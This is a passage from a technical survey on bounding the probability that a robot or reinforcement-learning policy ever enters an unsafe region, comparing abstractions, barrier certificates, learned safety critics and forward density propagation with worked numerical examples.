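More recently, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) removed the limit on the number of steps for a different class of systems, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. Their policies always choose the same action in a given state, but the action's outcome may be random. The states consist of whole numbers within fixed limits, so there are finitely many, though far too many to list. Where the model leaves open which of several transitions follows an action, they assume the worst.

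They group states by whether certain linear inequalities hold, starting with the single condition that separates U from everything else. The highest probability of ever reaching U in this crude model is an upper bound on the true probability. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, they look for a set of paths into U whose combined probability also exceeds it, and check whether the real network would follow these paths from one common starting state. If it would, they have proved the policy unsafe. If not, they usually add inequalities that rule out the false alarm and try again. The procedure always finishes because there are only finitely many states. By varying the tolerance, they also obtain a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds shows how loose the result is.

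The experiments covered 32 combinations of task and policy. The tasks were stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles and transporting packages, and the policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. Each run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, and the procedure finished on 16 combinations. For a policy with 64 units per layer and four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the probability of ever having too many blocks on the table is between 0.17 and 0.19. On all four transport problems, it ran out of time or memory after showing only that the probability was between 0.1 and 1.

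These results compare well with those of existing general-purpose programs for checking probabilistic models, which solved only one of the 32 problems. Yet ten of the 16 completed analyses established only that the policy fails at least 95% of the time, and the lowest upper bound on any policy's failure probability was 0.19. Under the standard setting, the analysis stops once the upper and lower bounds are within 0.05 of each other, so it is not designed to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Vinzent and colleagues also say there is little research on verifying neural policies with probabilistic behaviour.

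An unlimited horizon makes sense only if some runs can avoid U for ever, for instance by finishing the task.

### Certificates that never rise on average

Another way to prove a bound avoids both the regions and the step-by-step recursion. Suppose that one can find a function V of the state with three properties:

- V is never negative;
- V is at least 1 everywhere in U;
- from any state outside U, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its present value.

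Then F(H) is at most V(x_0) for every horizon H, where x_0 is the starting state. The proof uses the backward recursion. F_0 is 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, so it is nowhere greater than V. If F_k is nowhere greater than V, then outside U

F_(k+1)(x) = average of F_k(x′) ≤ average of V(x′) ≤ V(x),

and inside U, F_(k+1)(x) is 1, which is at most V(x). The inequality therefore passes from each round to the next.

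A quantity that never rises on average is a supermartingale. One example is a gambler's money in games that give the player no advantage. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10. Similarly, an agent that starts where V is 0.1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a state where V is 1. Control theorists call a function like V a stochastic barrier function.

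No useful V exists for the three-state agent. It enters U eventually with probability 1, so V would have to be at least 1 in its starting state. The usual remedy is to let V rise by up to β on average per step. The same proof then gives

F(H) ≤ V(x_0) + βH.

For the three-state agent and H = 100, the best choice is V = 0 in A, 0.188 in B and 1 in U. V then rises by an average of 0.00288 per step from both A and B, so the bound on F(100) is 28.8%, reasonably close to the true 24.7%. The bound reaches 100% at step 347, which is the mean entry time, and no other choice of V does better from then on. Setting V = 0 in both A and B gives a much worse bound of 500% at H = 100, because V then rises by an average of 0.05 per step from B.

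That example shows why V is hard to choose. β has to cover the worst state outside U, even if the agent hardly ever visits it. Raising V in dangerous states reduces the rise from those states but increases the rise from the states that lead to them.

### Barriers and abstractions compared

Laurenti and Lahijanian show that barriers and interval abstractions are two approximations of the same backward recursion. An abstraction replaces F_k with a function that is constant within each region and at least as high as F_k everywhere. A barrier replaces F_0 with a smoother, higher function and the individual steps with a single worst-case rise, β. As the regions shrink, the abstraction's bound converges to the true value. Barriers have no such guarantee, because the same β must cover the entire safe set.

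They compared the two on a very simple system, a point on a line that moves at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point starts between −0.25 and 0.25, U is everything outside the interval from −1 to 1, and the horizon is ten steps.

| Method | Upper bound on F(10) |
|---|---|
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Barrier, polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
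| Barrier, neural network | 19.8% |
| Barrier, 1 in U and 0 elsewhere | 100% |
| Abstraction, cells of width 0.1 | 24.9% |
| Abstraction, cells of width 0.02 | 2.5% |
| True value | 1.2% |

The best barrier in the table gives a bound about 14 times the true value, and raising the polynomial's degree above 8 hardly improves it. The finer abstraction is within a factor of about two. It needs only 100 cells for one variable, but the same resolution for a system with six variables needs a trillion. Barriers often avoid the grid if the system's equations are polynomials, but the number of terms in the barrier polynomial still rises steeply with the number of variables. If the barrier is a neural network, the work of proving it valid grows exponentially with the number of variables.

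These bounds are all correct, but a risk manager would get a very different impression of the system depending on which one they used. A low bound is strong evidence of safety within the model, but a high bound may be due more to the looseness of the method than to the agent's behavior.

### Learning a certificate together with the policy

Researchers can rarely find V by hand for a neural policy, so they have trained a second network to represent it. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) combines this approach with a requirement that the agent reach a target. Its certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, has a value of at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in U. Until the agent reaches the target, V must fall on average by at least a fixed amount at every step, except where it already exceeds 1/(1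 − p).

For p = 0.9, V would have to increase tenfold before the agent could enter U, and by the gambler's argument this happens with probability at most 10%. V cannot keep falling forever, because it is never negative. The agent must therefore eventually reach either the target or a high value of V, and it reaches the target without entering U with probability at least 90%. The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies only until the agent reaches the target, so it doesn't cover a robot that delivers one load safely and then sets off with the next.

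Training alternates between a learner, which adjusts the policy and the certificate to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states, and a verifier, which checks the conditions on a grid. Since no grid contains every state, the verifier requires a slightly larger fall in V at each grid point than the definition does. The margin depends on the spacing of the grid and on how fast the policy, the certificate and the system can change between points. Any state where the verifier finds a violation is added to the learner's samples.

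Within three hours per attempt, this produced certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a system with two variables, 92.1% for a balancing pole with random disturbances and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. The probability of entering U before reaching the target is therefore at most 6.7%, 7.9% and 9.6%, respectively. The proofs cover networks with two layers of 128 units and hold over unlimited time, but the bounds are too high for operators who tolerate a risk of only 1%.

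Another of their experiments is closer to the task of assessing an agent that someone else has trained. They trained three policies only briefly, kept them fixed, and tried to learn a certificate for each, but all three attempts failed. When the program could also change the policy, it found certificates of 96.7% and 80.9% for two of the tasks but still failed on the pole. Valid certificates may exist that the program did not find, so the failures do not prove that the original policies were unsafe. The successes with adjustable policies suggest that training an agent to be certifiable is easier than certifying one after the fact.

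### Keeping the bound while the policy changes

Certificates can also restrict how a policy changes during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, Huh and Yang (2020) start with a policy whose entry probability is below a tolerance α and improve it in stages. They expand the state to include a record of any entry into U, as Schmid and colleagues later did.

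At each stage, the certificate is the current policy's entry probability plus a small allowance for every step until the run ends. The allowance is the unused risk divided by the expected length of the run. If α is 1%, the current policy's entry probability is 0.4% and a run lasts 600 steps on average, the allowance is 0.001% per step. If there are several starting states, the smallest of their allowances applies. Under the current policy, the certificate then falls by the allowance at each step, on average. A new policy may take somewhat riskier actions, and its total entry probability will still stay below α as long as the certificate doesn't rise on average.

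The argument guarantees that every new policy is within the tolerance wherever the old one was, provided that the entry probabilities are exact. Huh and Yang want to avoid needing a model of the environment, so they estimate these probabilities from experience. In their version for large state spaces, a neural network supplies the estimates and a training penalty replaces the strict condition. As a result, training can produce a policy whose entry probability exceeds α.

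### Checking only the present moment

A robot that makes ten decisions a second doesn't have time to run a long recursion before each one. Many controllers therefore check only whether the next movement keeps the robot inside the safe set with high probability. Small risks can then add up over a long deployment, or the robot can move into a position that is still inside the safe set but from which it can no longer avoid U.

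Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, propose a check that is just as quick but accounts for the future. Before deployment, they calculate each state's probability of staying safe over a coming period, such as the next ten seconds. During deployment, the controller calculates how an action would change this probability in the next instant. The action may lower the probability if it is comfortably above the required level, but at or below that level the probability must not fall on average. For a broad class of systems, this rule is a linear condition on the action, which a computer can solve very quickly. The original controller can be a neural network that nobody has analysed.

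They tested the condition on a point moving along a line, with a controller that pushes it towards U. The new condition kept the average probability of staying safe close to the 90% target, while three older methods that account only for the immediate future fell short of it with comparable settings. In a harder version, the controller has no effect once the point comes within a certain distance of U, and the point then drifts in. The probability of staying safe fell to zero with each of the older methods and stayed near 80% with the new condition, which is still below the target. The theorem assumes that the probability varies smoothly with the state and starts above the target, and the sudden loss of control may have broken one of these assumptions.

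The guarantee also covers less than F(H) does. Under it, for every moment t, the period that begins at t is free of violations with at least the required probability. Agent 2 spends one randomly placed block of ten steps in U in every run of 1,000 steps, yet it would meet a 90% requirement for periods of 90 steps. When the violation is contact with a person, the operators would have to choose a period that covers the whole deployment.

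With a period that long, the calculation before deployment is the original problem again, because it requires S(H), the probability of staying safe for the whole deployment. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating S(H) from simulated runs or by an approximate backward recursion, and both require a model of the system.

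## Learning the entry probability from experience

A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that estimates the probability of later entering U, given a state or a state and an action. It is trained on transitions the agent has made, so it can approximate the result of the backward recursion without a model of the system.

Let C(x) be the critic's output for state x. Whenever the agent moves from x to x′, the training program calculates a target. The target is 1 if x′ is in U, and otherwise it is C(x′), the critic's own output for the next state. The program then moves C(x) a small part of the way towards the target:

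C(x) ← C(x) + α × (target − C(x)),

where α might be 0.01. This is called temporal-difference learning. It works without the transition probabilities because likely next states appear often in the data and unlikely ones seldom, so the targets average out to the weighted average in the recursion.

Learning can be slow, however. Suppose the critic for the three-state agent starts at 0 everywhere. Its estimates stay at 0 until the first entry. If that entry comes from the degraded state B, C(B) rises to 0.01. C(A) stays at 0 until the agent next drifts from A to B, and then it rises to only 0.0001. Each update carries information about an entry back by only one step.

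The alternative is to wait until a run is over and label each of its states 1 if the agent entered U within the next k steps and 0 if not. The critic then learns to predict these labels. The labels don't depend on the critic's own errors, but they take time to collect. For the warehouse robot and a k of one million, each label requires up to 28 hours of driving, and the last million states of a run without an entry have no valid label. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) criticise this approach as lengthy and instead use a value network to learn the long-run probability of staying safe. They also mention critics designed to output an upper bound, and warn that the resulting policies tend to be too cautious.

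One-step targets have another defect if there is no horizon. A critic that outputs 1 everywhere matches its targets perfectly, even if the agent never enters U. One remedy is to give the critic the number of remaining steps, k, as an input. The target for C(x, k) is then C(x′, k − 1), and C(x, 0) is 0 outside U, so the critic estimates F_k(x) itself. But the network has to learn a value for every k, and errors at short horizons carry over to longer ones. Most researchers use a discount instead.

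### How a discount changes the output

With a discount, the critic's value is 1 in U, and the target elsewhere is γ × C(x′). Any error in C(x′) shrinks by the factor γ each round, so there is only one solution. That solution is the average of γ^τ, the discounted entry cost described earlier, not F(H).

With γ = 0.99, a state from which the agent is certain to enter U in 500 steps gets a value of 0.0066. A state with a 1% chance of entry at the next step, and none after that, gets 0.0099. The critic therefore ranks the second state as riskier, although F(1000) is 100% for the first and 1% for the second.

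For the three-state agent, the correct discounted values happen to be close to F(100):

| | Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | F(100) | F(1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in A | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.945 |
| Start in B | 0.360 | 0.390 | 0.956 |

Reading the first column as the risk of a thousand-step deployment would underestimate that risk by a factor of about four in A. Raising γ lengthens the effective horizon but makes learning less stable. If each round of fitting adds an error of up to e, the final error can reach e/(1 − γ), which is 100e for γ = 0.99 and 1,000,000e for γ = 0.999999. The EigenSafe method avoids the discount by learning the long-run rate at which the probability of survival decays.

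Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a "reachability estimation function" as the probability that a run ever violates the constraint, and prove that it satisfies the undiscounted recursion. In training, however, they add a discount to ensure convergence, an early example of the gap between definition and practice. Their algorithm, RESPO, uses the estimated probability p as a weight, so the policy mainly pursues reward where p is low and mainly reduces violations where p is high. The critic that estimates p learns more slowly than the policy because p should describe the safest policy rather than the current one. When they made this critic learn faster or slower than their theory requires, the reward fell.

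RESPO had the best balance of reward and violations in simulated tasks with up to 76 input variables. In one of them, a running robot, it had no violations and the highest reward among the safety methods. However, the main experiments did not measure the error in p. A critic that ranks states well can guide training even if its probabilities are wrong.

Such rankings can be coarse. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic with a discount of 0.97 and treats a state and action as safe if the critic's output is at most 0.1. The threshold has to be above zero because approximation errors make the output positive almost everywhere. With these settings, an entry certain to happen in 76 steps has a value of 0.099, so the state and action leading to it count as safe. Yang and colleagues note that the threshold is valid only if there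 is a fixed limit on the number of steps before a violation.

### Looking several steps ahead

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses targets between one-step updates and full-episode labels. Its critic estimates a safety margin rather than a probability. The critic predicts the highest future value of a signal that measures how close the robot is to a violation and is positive during one. For each update, the program draws a random number of steps, 100 on average in the main setting, and takes the highest signal over those steps. It also includes the critic's own value at the end in that maximum, with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows.

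A margin cannot be converted into F(H). Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of colliding, which gives a signal of +1, and otherwise keeps a safe distance, which gives a signal of −1. The average signal is −0.8, which counts as safe.

The method was tested on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with an already trained policy, first in simulation and then on the real robot. The baseline was a discounted critic with one-step targets. A third critic learned from complete episodes, which the paper describes as impractical outside controlled tests. The table shows how often each critic classified a state as safe when a violation occurred later in the run.

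| | One-step targets | λ-Reachability | Complete episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real robot, flat ground | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

In the simulation on flat ground, the mean squared error of the margin was 0.09, compared with 1.04 for one-step targets and 0.05 for complete episodes. The longer targets clearly help, but the critics learned in simulation and did much worse on the real robot. On real flat ground, a version that looked an average of only two steps ahead missed slightly fewer violations (18.8%), possibly because noisy sensors make distant events harder to predict. The researchers caused violations by pushing the robot or throwing balls at it, so the results provide little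 evidence about rare violations.

### Filling in states with few samples

A critic has to estimate the risk in states that the agent has seldom or never visited. One method bases the estimate on similar states. In *Model-Free Stochastic Reachability Using Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, Thorpe and Oishi (2019) run the backward recursion directly on a set of collected transitions. They estimate the average of F_k over the states that follow x by taking a weighted sum of F_k at all the observed next states. The weights depend on how closely each transition's starting state resembles x, as measured by a function called a kernel.

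Their test system was a point with a position and a speed, both subject to random disturbances. They used 1,024 sampled transitions to estimate the probability of staying within fixed limits for three steps, and compared the result with a conventional recursion on a grid. The largest error was 0.074, and the calculation took 0.4 seconds, compared with 32 for the grid. They also applied the method to a system with 10,000 variables, but no existing method could compute a correct answer to check it against. An error of 7.4 percentage points is too large for estimating a risk of 1%, even over three steps, and their bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of steps.

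Physics can also help fill the gaps. In *Physics-Informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2024) first express survival, a product over time, as a sum of rewards. They include the remaining time in the state and give a reward of 1 to a run that reaches the end without entering U. The expected sum is then S(H), so standard methods apply.

They then use a differential equation that the probability has to satisfy. For a fixed policy and a system with one variable x that changes continuously, the probability F of entering U within time T obeys

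∂F/∂T = a(x) ∂F/∂x + ½ s(x)² ∂²F/∂x²,

where a(x) is the average speed of x and s(x) is the strength of the random disturbances. F is 1 at the edge of U and, for T = 0, 0 everywhere outside U. This is the continuous form of the backward recursion. The training penalises the network for violating the equation as well as for disagreeing with the data. Since the equation links each state to its neighbours, it constrains the estimate even where there are no samples.

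With the right equation, one can calculate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. For example, if a point starts at distance d from U with no average motion, and d is three times the standard deviation of its total random movement over the deployment, F is 0.27%. But this calculation requires accurate knowledge of the disturbances. If they are 20% stronger than assumed, F is 1.24%, more than four times as high, and the mistake would be hard to detect in data from states far from U.

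### The safety paradox

A safety critic learns from violations, so it gets fewer examples to learn from as the policy improves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, success produces more examples of success. Yang and colleagues call the critic's problem the safety paradox. As the policy becomes safer, the critic becomes less accurate, and since the critic guides the next change to the policy, the policy can become less safe again.

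Their theoretical argument concerns a discounted critic that averages γ^τ over K runs from the same state. If the entry time has mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ.

A safer policy takes longer to enter U, which raises μ. Under some further assumptions, they prove that it also raises σ, so both terms grow. They illustrate this with an agent that moves along a line, one step at a time. If U is ten steps to the right and the agent moves right with probability 0.9, it takes 12.5 steps on average to enter, with a standard deviation of 2.7. At a probability of 0.6, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 35. (The formula for the variance in the paper contains the square of the distance where it should contain the distance itself, but this doesn't change the direction of the effect.)

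This proof concerns an upper bound on the error, and the bound can rise without the error rising. Its second term doesn't shrink as K grows, although the real error of an average does. The theorem about σ also assumes that the agent moves towards a violation at least half the time and eventually enters U. It therefore compares a dangerous policy with a somewhat less dangerous one, not with a policy that usually finishes its task safely.

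A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion for F(H). If N independent runs start in the same state, the standard error of the observed share of entries is the square root of F(1 − F)/N. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points when F is 10%, or 3% of the true value. When F is 0.01%, it is 0.01 percentage points, or 100% of the true value. As the agent gets safer, the absolute error falls but the relative error rises. The paradox matters most to operators who can tolerate only a very small F.

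Yang and colleagues propose training a second policy that seeks violations while staying similar to the first. When the critic rates more than 95% of states as safe, the second policy collects half of the data. Without a correction, the critic would learn the risk of a mixture of the two policies, so the program weights each sample from the second policy by how likely the first policy was to take the same actions. Each weight is a product over steps, so it can become tiny. If every action is 10% less likely under the first policy, the weight after 100 steps is 0.00003. In tests on eight tasks, allowing the policies to differ twice as much raised the average normalised cost from 0.003 to 0.060.

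They compared versions with and without the second policy on 14 simulated tasks. Without it, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks. Adding it raised that share about tenfold in most tasks. The critic's error was more tightly concentrated around zero with the second policy in the four tasks for which they show it. In one navigation task, violating steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, with almost the same reward.

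These results fit the paradox, but they compare the final critics of two training methods. Tracking the critic's error as a single policy becomes safer would test the paradox more directly. The remedy requires deliberate violations, so Yang and colleagues intend it only for simulators. Replaying stored violations more often avoids the need for deliberate ones, but helps little when only a few are stored.

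### How much data a guarantee needs

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prove how many samples are necessary to find a good policy that meets a limit on the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a budget. F(H) is a probability of this kind if U is absorbing and every step in U has a cost of 1. The total then depends only on the entry time, so one can choose a budget that only entries by step H exceed.

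They collect samples of what follows each combination of state and action, and construct a range of plausible transition probabilities. As with interval abstraction, the least favourable values then give an upper bound on the risk. The same samples serve for every policy, so there is no need to test each one separately. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples for each state and action is

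1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²),

where ε is the acceptable loss of reward and ρ is a safety margin. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best policy whose risk is at least ρ below the limit. For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the second term is a million, and for ρ = 0.001 it is 100 million. The margin can't be larger than the permitted risk, so the formula demands more data as the limit gets stricter.

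Lu and Yi also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. That lower bound is not specific to very small limits, for which less data may be enough. The upper bound assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes, a suitable planning program is available, and the learner can sample any state on demand. The last assumption removes much of the safety paradox, because the learner can sample dangerous states that a safe agent would rarely visit.

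One test used a simulated power network and a battery, with a permitted risk of 15%. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best policy in all 60. When it can't certify any policy, it reports the problem as unresolved, which is more useful to an operator than an unsupported estimate.

### Checking calibration

A critic is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often entry occurs. For example, the agent should enter U within k steps from 10% of the states to which the critic assigns a 10% probability of entry within k steps. To check this, engineers collect new test runs, group the states by predicted probability, and compare each group's average prediction with the share of its states from which the agent entered U within k steps. States from the same run are not independent, so using one state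 from each run is safest. For a discounted critic, engineers must compare the average prediction with the average of γ^τ instead.

Calibration alone doesn't make a critic useful. A critic that gives every state the average entry probability of the test runs passes the calibration test but cannot distinguish A from B. The test result also depends on which states the runs visit, and a deployment may lead the agent to different states.

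The check is reliable where entries are common, but operators usually want an agent for which they are very rare. This table shows what to expect from 10,000 independent runs in each group:

| Predicted probability | Entries if the prediction is correct | Entries if the true probability is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 1 | about 10 |
| 0.0001% | none in 99% of tests | none in 90% of tests |

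In the last row, the test can hardly distinguish a correct prediction from one that is ten times too low. If there are no entries in 10,000 runs, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 0.03%, which is 300 times the prediction. They would need about three million runs without an entry to conclude with the same confidence that it is below the predicted 0.0001%.

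Good calibration in the riskier groups doesn't solve this problem. The critic learned its predictions for those groups from observed entries, but its lowest predictions are for parts of the data with no entries, so they depend mainly on how the network generalises. Checking the critic against its own one-step targets doesn't help either, because a critic that outputs 0 everywhere matches every target in a data set without entries.

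## Propagating the state distribution forwards

One can also compute the probability of entering U by working forwards from the start of the deployment rather than backwards from U. This method takes the probability distribution over starting states and moves it through the closed-loop system one step at a time. Each step removes the probability that enters U, and the total removed is the probability that the agent enters U during the deployment.

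Let p_t(x) be the probability that after t steps the agent is in state x and has not yet entered U. For every state x′ outside U,

p_(t+1)(x′) = the sum, over all states x outside U, of p_t(x) × P(x → x′),

where P(x → x′) is the probability of moving from x to x′. The same sum for the states x′ inside U gives the probability to remove at step t + 1. The total removed by step H is F(H), and the remainder is S(H). If the states are continuous, p_t is a density and the sums become integrals.

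For the three-state agent that starts in A, the calculation gives:

| Step | In A | In B | Removed at this step | Removed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.017 | 0.0015 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.973 | 0.023 | 0.0018 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.724 | 0.029 | 0.0022 | 0.247 |

The last column agrees with the backward recursion.

The two calculations agree because, at any step t, F(H) equals the probability removed so far plus the sum of p_t(x) × F_(H−t)(x) over the surviving states. This total is the backward answer at t = 0 and the forward answer at t = H. *Optimal Safe Controller Synthesis* (Chen, Ahmadi and Ames, 2019) proves a similar equivalence for discounted costs in systems without random disturbances. The backward calculation takes less computation when comparing many starting states, because it covers all of them at once.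 The forward calculation takes less when there is one known starting distribution and the agent reaches only a small part of the state space. If conditions change during the deployment, for instance if the aisles fill up at noon, a single forward pass still gives F for every horizon, while the backward method needs a new pass for each. Errors in the transition probabilities accumulate in both methods.

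### Continuous motion

Suppose first that a system moves without random disturbances and only its starting state is uncertain. If f(x) is its velocity in state x, the density ρ(x, t) obeys the Liouville equation:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρf) = 0.

It means that the density at a point changes only through the difference between what flows in and what flows out. The density also has a simple form along a single trajectory. The divergence ∇·f measures how fast neighbouring trajectories spread apart, and

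dρ/dt = −ρ × ∇·f.

If a robot moves back towards the middle of an aisle at a speed equal to its distance from the middle divided by T, the divergence is −1/T, so neighbouring trajectories converge and the density along each of them grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) in every period T.

No probability leaves the system in this equation. Chen and colleagues use a more general form with a supply term on the right-hand side, which is positive where new states appear and negative where states exit. Such a term could remove all probability that reaches the edge of U, but Chen and colleagues use the negative part for a discount. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021) set the term to zero for every system they study in *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, so a trajectory that hits an obstacle continues through it.

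For a system with random disturbances, the Fokker–Planck equation replaces the Liouville equation. With one variable x, average speed a(x) and disturbances of strength s(x), it is

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(aρ)/∂x + ½ ∂²(s²ρ)/∂x².

Setting ρ to zero at the edge of U makes U absorbing. The density must be zero there because a randomly jolted agent right next to the edge will almost certainly cross it within the next instant. F(T) is then 1 minus the total probability remaining outside U at time T. Hoshino and Nakahira's physics-informed critic uses the backward version of the equation for ρ.

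### Reading the entry probability off an unabsorbed density

Without the absorbing condition, the same equations give the probability of being in U at each moment, which can be thousands of times lower than the probability of ever entering U. Using it as the entry probability is tempting partly because one unabsorbed density works for any choice of U, while an absorbed density must be recalculated whenever U changes.

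In the three-state example, suppose that the agent spends one step in U after each entry and then returns to A. The probability that it is in U at step 100 is only about 0.29%, because most runs that entered U have already left it, but F(100) is still 24.7%.

The size of the error depends on how readily the system leaves U. In Brownian motion, for example, random jolts push a point equally in both directions. If the point's total movement over the deployment has a standard deviation of 1 and U begins at a distance of 3, the point is in U at the end with a probability of 0.00135. But once it has reached the edge, it is equally likely to finish on either side, so for every path that ends inside U there is another that touched the edge and ended outside. The entry probability is therefore twice as high, 0.0027. Solving the equation with an absorbing edge gives the same answer. The density outside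 U is then a normal curve centred on the starting point minus an identical curve centred at a distance of 6, the starting point's mirror image behind the edge. The area under this density outside U is the probability of never entering, 0.99865 − 0.00135 = 0.9973.

An error of a factor of two might be tolerable, but most controllers pull the system back towards a target, which makes the error far larger. Suppose that the warehouse robot's sideways distance from its path has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and that a deviation shrinks on average to 37% of its size within a relaxation time of one second. U begins 40 centimetres to one side, at four standard deviations. Once the process has settled, its unabsorbed density is a fixed bell curve, with only 0.00003 of the probability in U at any instant.

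For a process of this kind with a barrier at b standard deviations, the mean entry time from the centre, in relaxation times, is

√(2π) × the integral from 0 to b of e^(y²/2) Φ(y) dy,

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. With b = 4, this is about 2,020 relaxation times. The rate of entry is then about 0.0005 per relaxation time, and

F(10,000 relaxation times) ≈ 1 − e^(−10,000/2,020) ≈ 99.3%.

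The robot almost certainly enters U within 10,000 seconds (less than three hours), although the probability of finding it there at a random moment is about 1 in 32,000. It spends about a third of a second in U over that period, divided among several short visits. A common approximation for high barriers gives the rate as b × e^(−b²/2)/√(2π), or 0.00054, which is about 8% too high here. F is very sensitive to the distance to U, and would be about 7% if U began at five standard deviations.

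The shape of the density does not reveal this. After 10,000 seconds, the absorbed density has almost the same shape as the unabsorbed one except near the edge, but its total is 0.007 instead of 1. A program that rescales the density to a total of 1 after each step therefore discards the answer, unless it also keeps the product of the totals it divides by, which is S(H).

Recent research on safe learning is open to the same misreading. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) aims to keep trajectories in a safe region with high probability while an algorithm learns how a system responds to its controls. It defines the safety of a control up to time T as the probability of being safe at the least safe moment up to T. It also describes this as the minimal probability of remaining within the safe region, which could be mistaken for S(T). By this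 definition, the settled robot is 99.997% safe over 10,000 seconds, but it has less than a 1% chance of staying out of U for that long. The paper's proof is about this quantity, so a control that is 90% safe in this sense can still have an entry probability as high as 100%.

### Crossings between time steps

An absorbing calculation can also miss entries if it checks for them only at separate moments. For the Brownian point with U at three standard deviations, a program that checks the position at 100 evenly spaced times and removes the paths it finds in U gives an entry probability of about 0.0022. With 10,000 checks, the result is about 0.00265, compared with the true 0.0027. The shortfall is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks, so halving it takes four times as many checks.

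For Brownian motion, the correction is exact. If the point is outside U at both ends of a time step of length Δt, at distances u and v from the edge, the probability that it crossed the edge in between is e^(−2uv/(s²Δt)). A simulation can remove this share of the path's probability at each step. If both distances equal s√Δt, the standard deviation of the movement in one step, the share is e^(−2), or 13.5%. For other systems, the formula is a good approximation if the steps are short enough for the speed and the disturbances to stay roughly constant.

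For the robot that returns to its path, checking once per relaxation time finds an entry in only about 27% of runs of 10,000 seconds. Boole's inequality doesn't help, because it doesn't account for entries between checks. The probabilities of being in U at the 10,000 checks add up to only 0.32, which is an upper limit on the chance that a check finds the robot in U.

Fast, predictable motion causes the same difficulty. Suppose a robot drives at one metre per second towards a prohibited strip that is 10 centimetres wide and 20 metres ahead, and its starting position is uncertain by up to 10 metres. Every run crosses the strip, so the probability of entry is 1. With one check per second, the probabilities of being in the strip at each check add up to 0.1. With ten checks per second they add up to 1, and with a hundred they add up to 10.

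Operators have to decide whether it counts if the agent enters the prohibited region between two decisions. Contact with a person clearly counts, so the state at each decision should record any contact since the previous one.

### Grids, particles and Gaussian approximations

For most systems, the forward equations have no closed-form solution. A program can divide the state space into cells and move probability between them, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Density Propagation with Characteristics-based Deep Learning*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Venturi and colleagues (2019) point out a further difficulty, specific to forward propagation. They note that the region containing nearly all the probability can twist into thin curves, which require an extremely fine grid. They consider the Liouville equation challenging to solve directly even with few variables.

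Another approach is to simulate many copies of the agent, called particles, and delete each one when it enters U. The share deleted by step H estimates F(H). This is the same as counting the runs that enter U, so it works with any number of variables but is imprecise when entries are rare.

Kernel density estimation turns the surviving particles into a smooth density by replacing each one with a small bump and adding the bumps together. The bumps extend into areas with no particles, which matters little in the middle of the distribution but a lot in the tail. If the true density is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each bump is one with a standard deviation of 0.3, the smoothed curve's standard deviation is 1.04 on average. This is only 4% too large, but it doubles the probability beyond four standard deviations. If U is absorbing, the bumps of particles near its edge also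 put some probability back inside U.

The method that requires the least computation keeps only the mean and covariance matrix of the state and assumes that the distribution is normal. It tends to underestimate the tail if the agent is much less precise in some situations than in others, as learned policies often are. Suppose that the robot's position error has a standard deviation of 1 in 99% of situations and 5 in the rest, and that U begins at a distance of 5. The probability of being in U is 0.16%, but a normal distribution with the same overall variance gives 0.00036%, which is more than 400 times too low. Removing the probability that enters U also makes the remaining distribution non-normal, so the approximation gets worse with each repetition.

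### Networks that learn the density

A neural network can represent a density without a grid. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues simulate sample trajectories, calculate the density along each one with the trajectory form of the Liouville equation, and train a network to predict its logarithm from the state and time. Using the logarithm keeps the predicted density positive. They also penalise the network for violating the equation at points without data, as Hoshino and Nakahira do with their critic. For long horizons, they first train on a short period and extend it in stages.

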